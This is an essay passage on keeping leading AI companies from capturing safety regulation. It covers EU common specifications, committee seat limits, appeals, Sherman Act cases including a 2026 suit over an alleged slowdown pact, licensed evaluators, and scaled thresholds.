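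Leading companies have also often opposed regulation, as Altman did before the Senate in 2025. A company that expected a rule to protect it would have little reason to object. Their opposition is fair evidence of what they want but weaker evidence of the rules' effects, since a law can help a company regardless of whether the company wanted it, as the GDPR did when it increased Google's market share.

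The short gap would also make a follower's delay unusually valuable to a leader. Suppose a future law required approval before release, and the leader, with its large compliance team, got approval in 30 days while the follower needed 120. A follower 93 days behind in the lab would then reach the market 183 days after the leader, although both had met the same criterion.

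## Ways to limit incumbents' control over the rules

A regulator could close that gap by deciding every application within the same number of days, but only if it controls the process. Five kinds of safeguard could limit incumbents' control over the rules. Regulators have barely tried them on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### A public body that owns the predicate

A public body could write the condition, keep the test questions and decide on changes. In the EU, private standards organisations normally supply the detail, but Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" instead. It may do this if it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards organisations refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or did too little to protect fundamental rights. It must also expect that no suitable standard will be published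 in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. It must then consult an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics, and put the draft to the member states.

A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that uses another method must show that the method is at least equivalent. The EU has used common specifications in medicine, for example to set how many samples HIV test makers must run and how accurate the results must be.

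Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use this power more often. They propose a "twin track", summarised in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards organisations would keep the work that suits them, such as product compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take over where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects, or where the subject is politically contested. For example, standards organisations would set a file format for signed training logs, and the Commission would set the acceptable error rate for software that screens job applicants.

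Somebody would have to assign each subject to a track, and companies would lobby for the track they expected to be friendlier. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria. The Commission would also need engineers, and might hire the same consultants who now sit on the committees.

Public ownership also has to cover the whole predicate, including any test questions it relies on. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes Chinese requirements under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on one list and at most 5 per cent of those on another. A state-authorised committee set the percentages, but each developer compiles its own lists of at least 500 questions. A developer could pass easily by filling the first list with crude requests that any model would refuse and the second with harmless ones, such as requests for recipes.

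### Balanced committees and a right of appeal

Where committees still set the criteria, membership rules can stop one industry from dominating. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has a benchmark for safety standards that no interest category should hold more than a third of the seats. The wiring code had a similar limit, but the steel companies got around it because it did not apply to the final vote. A limit therefore has to cover every stage at which someone can block a text.

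Whoever defines the categories can defeat a limit on each category's share of seats. Suppose a committee of 12 has four seats for AI developers, four for cloud and chip companies, and four for everyone else. No category holds more than a third of the seats, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models, sell cloud computing and design chips. They and companies that depend on them could hold eight seats. Counting seats by corporate group and by who pays each member would prevent this, if members had to disclose their clients.

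Small firms and charities often cannot spare anyone to attend standards meetings. The European Commission reports that StandICT, an EU-funded fellowship programme, has given over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts. That averages less than €8,000 each, enough for travel and some working time but not for the full-time staff a large company can assign. There is little evidence on whether such funding changes the standards. The funding can also make experts cautious about opposing whoever provides it.

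A right of appeal helps a developer that the drafters overlooked or shut out. ASME corrected its reading of the boiler code too late to save Hydrolevel's sales. An AI developer would need a decision within weeks from people who had not drafted the clause, and a published answer to show customers. The appeals panel would also need the predicate's source code, which a public log of every version could supply.

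A predicate can include the appeal. Suppose a rule requires a filter from an approved list, and let *f* be 1 if the developer uses one. Let *g* be 1 if the panel has signed a statement that the developer's own method is equally safe. In the encoding described earlier, where zero means true and "or" becomes multiplication, the clause reads

(f − 1)² · (g − 1)² = 0

and a developer passes with either the filter or the signature. The panel's signing key would then be worth capturing. Incumbents could also file appeals against a rule that lets rivals in, so the rule should stay in force while the panel decides.

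### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing by competitors, and judge most others under the "rule of reason". Under this rule, the plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition, the defendant may then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standard-setting because common standards can help buyers. In *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court tied this more lenient treatment to standards based on objective expert judgement and to procedures that keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

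A safety justification may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI laboratories to publish results on one biology test could still be legal, because it would help customers compare models. A private agreement that no laboratory may train a model below a certain loss would be harder to defend, because its purpose is to stop companies from improving their products.

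In September 2026, Amodei called on frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and acknowledged that some of this would need government support (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

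On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages and an injunction, and rely entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It also cites an OpenAI executive who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. They will have to show that the public statements amount to an agreement, rather than several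 executives supporting the same idea.

The request for a waiver drew suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

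In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support clearer protection through a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on an attempt to legislate that began before the lawsuit. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

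In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from its panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters from the Justice Department or the FTC reviewing a planned agreement in advance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that agencies would start weighing lost competition against safety, which they lack the expertise to do and which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Outdated guidance is easier to withdraw than an outdated statute. The two agencies are already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

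Advance review suits predicates well, because the agency can read the test and pass mark before anyone relies on them. In its letter, the agency could require that the talks be open to any developer and exclude prices and release dates. But competition law is mostly enforced after the damage is done, as it was for Hydrolevel, and it offers little defence against a skewed predicate that a legislature has adopted after open lobbying.

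### Licensed evaluators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators. Every developer must hire one of them. The regulators design the tests and compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits their results and can suspend or revoke a licence, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group license only testing companies whose methods give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists. Several countries could license the same regulator, so an entrant might gain access to several markets through one set of tests.

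Critics of Anthropic's draft bill worry that developers will pick the easiest evaluator, and that concern applies here too. Ball proposes a voluntary version that would discourage this. Certification by a licensed body would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If the government revoked a body's licence for negligence, all its clients would lose that protection at once. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since another client's accident could end their own protection. The deterrent weakens if every leading laboratory uses the same certifier, because officials may hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits.

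Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how the government should pay private regulators. A regulator can invest in good tests, at a cost of 1, or save the money and catch nobody. Developers see which it has done, and in the important case they behave safely only under a careful regulator. If the government pays *g* per developer, the regulators earn:

| The government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
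|---|---|---|
| Every regulator | g − 1 | g |
| Only for catching unsafe developers | −1 | 0 |
| Every regulator except those that missed an unsafe developer | g − 1 | 0 |

Paying a bounty for each unsafe developer looks efficient but fails, because a careful regulator deters unsafe behaviour and so has nobody to catch. With the payment rule in the last row, being careful is more profitable whenever *g* is above 1. The table assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share *q* of them, a careless regulator earns (1 − q)g on average, and care pays only if

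q × g > 1.

A government that catches one in five of regulators' misses would have to pay them more than five times the cost of good testing. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can lead to overregulation when risks are low. Their model matches 50 developers with 50 regulators instead of letting developers choose, so the pressure on regulators to be lax could be stronger in practice.

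An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more direct remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a failing reading as a pass, and the factories they audited cut pollution. AI evaluations are harder to recheck than smoke readings, but a government could adopt random assignment and central payment without waiting for better tests.

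The market's small size is a harder problem. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers cannot sustain competition among regulators, and the FRONTIER Act's top tier has about five. An evaluator with five clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, so each client would have power over it. Hadfield and Clark also warn that credit rating agencies had no formal government supervisor before the 2008 financial crisis and were legally protected when their ratings were mistaken. Their second warning is that the American aviation regulator had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. Licensing moves the capture problem from the developers to the evaluators, but it leaves the government fewer organisations to watch.

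### Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and duties scaled to size

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Better algorithms let a model below the threshold do more, while cheaper chips bring smaller developers above it. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year. The threshold that would keep covering the same level of ability after *t* years is

T(t) = T₀ / aᵗ.

If Nesov's guess of a threefold improvement in a year held for two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A run of that size costs about $15 million on the earlier assumptions about chip rental, or less than $8 million if prices halved in the meantime. Without a size test, each reduction in the threshold would therefore burden entrants more.

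Ball proposes regulating frontier companies rather than individual models, partly because some thresholds missed reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier. Such rules would become outdated more slowly, but they might not cover a small company with one dangerous model.

An expiry date forces a decision, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. If the duties end at expiry, a developer that dislikes them needs only to delay the vote. That developer has a reason to help finish the revision if a stricter interim rule takes over instead. Expiry also creates uncertainty for developers, who may build tools for a predicate that later lapses.

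Companies can also capture reviews of the rules. After the 2008 crisis, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply some rules to banks above $100 billion. The bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but found that the looser rules had contributed. Mid-sized banks gained more from the change than the largest banks did, so a reviewer should check which companies are just above the existing threshold.

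Scaling duties to size can remove the jump at a revenue threshold. A rule could charge developers 4 per cent of their revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $20 million, instead of imposing the full $20 million cost on every developer above the threshold. A developer with $510 million in revenue would pay $400,000, and one with $1 billion would pay the full amount. Developers paying less than the full amount would still need complete audits, so the agency would have to arrange the audits and recover the rest of the cost from larger companies. It would then depend on those companies for money, unless the legislature fixed the levy in advance.

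### Questions to ask of a proposed predicate

Suppose three leading laboratories ask an agency to adopt the following rule. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations passes if it scores at most 20 per cent on the laboratories' secret biology test, run with their software on chips from their list. Models released before 2027 are exempt. Each developer chooses an evaluator and pays it about $3 million per evaluation. The laboratories maintain the test, the software and the list, and the rule has no end date.

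The question about updates matters most, because whoever controls them can later reverse the other improvements.

| Question | Under the proposal | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the predicate? | The three laboratories | The agency, with approval from a body outside the industry and a public log of changes |
| Could a safe model fail? | Yes, if its developer uses unlisted chips | Accept any chip that can sign equivalent evidence |
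| Who chose the pass mark, and from what data? | The laboratories, whose own models score 12 to 18 per cent | Publish every score considered and the pass marks rejected |
| Who picks and pays the evaluator? | The developer | The agency assigns one and pays it from a levy |
| What does the smallest covered developer pay? | About $3 million on a $14 million training run, or 21 per cent | Scale the levy to revenue |
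| Who is exempt, and for how long? | The laboratories' existing models, permanently | End the exemption after a year and trace any training data those models wrote |
| Where can a failed developer appeal? | To the laboratories | To an independent panel that publishes its answer within 30 days |
| When does the rule end? | Never | After two years, with a stricter interim rule if nobody has agreed on a replacement |
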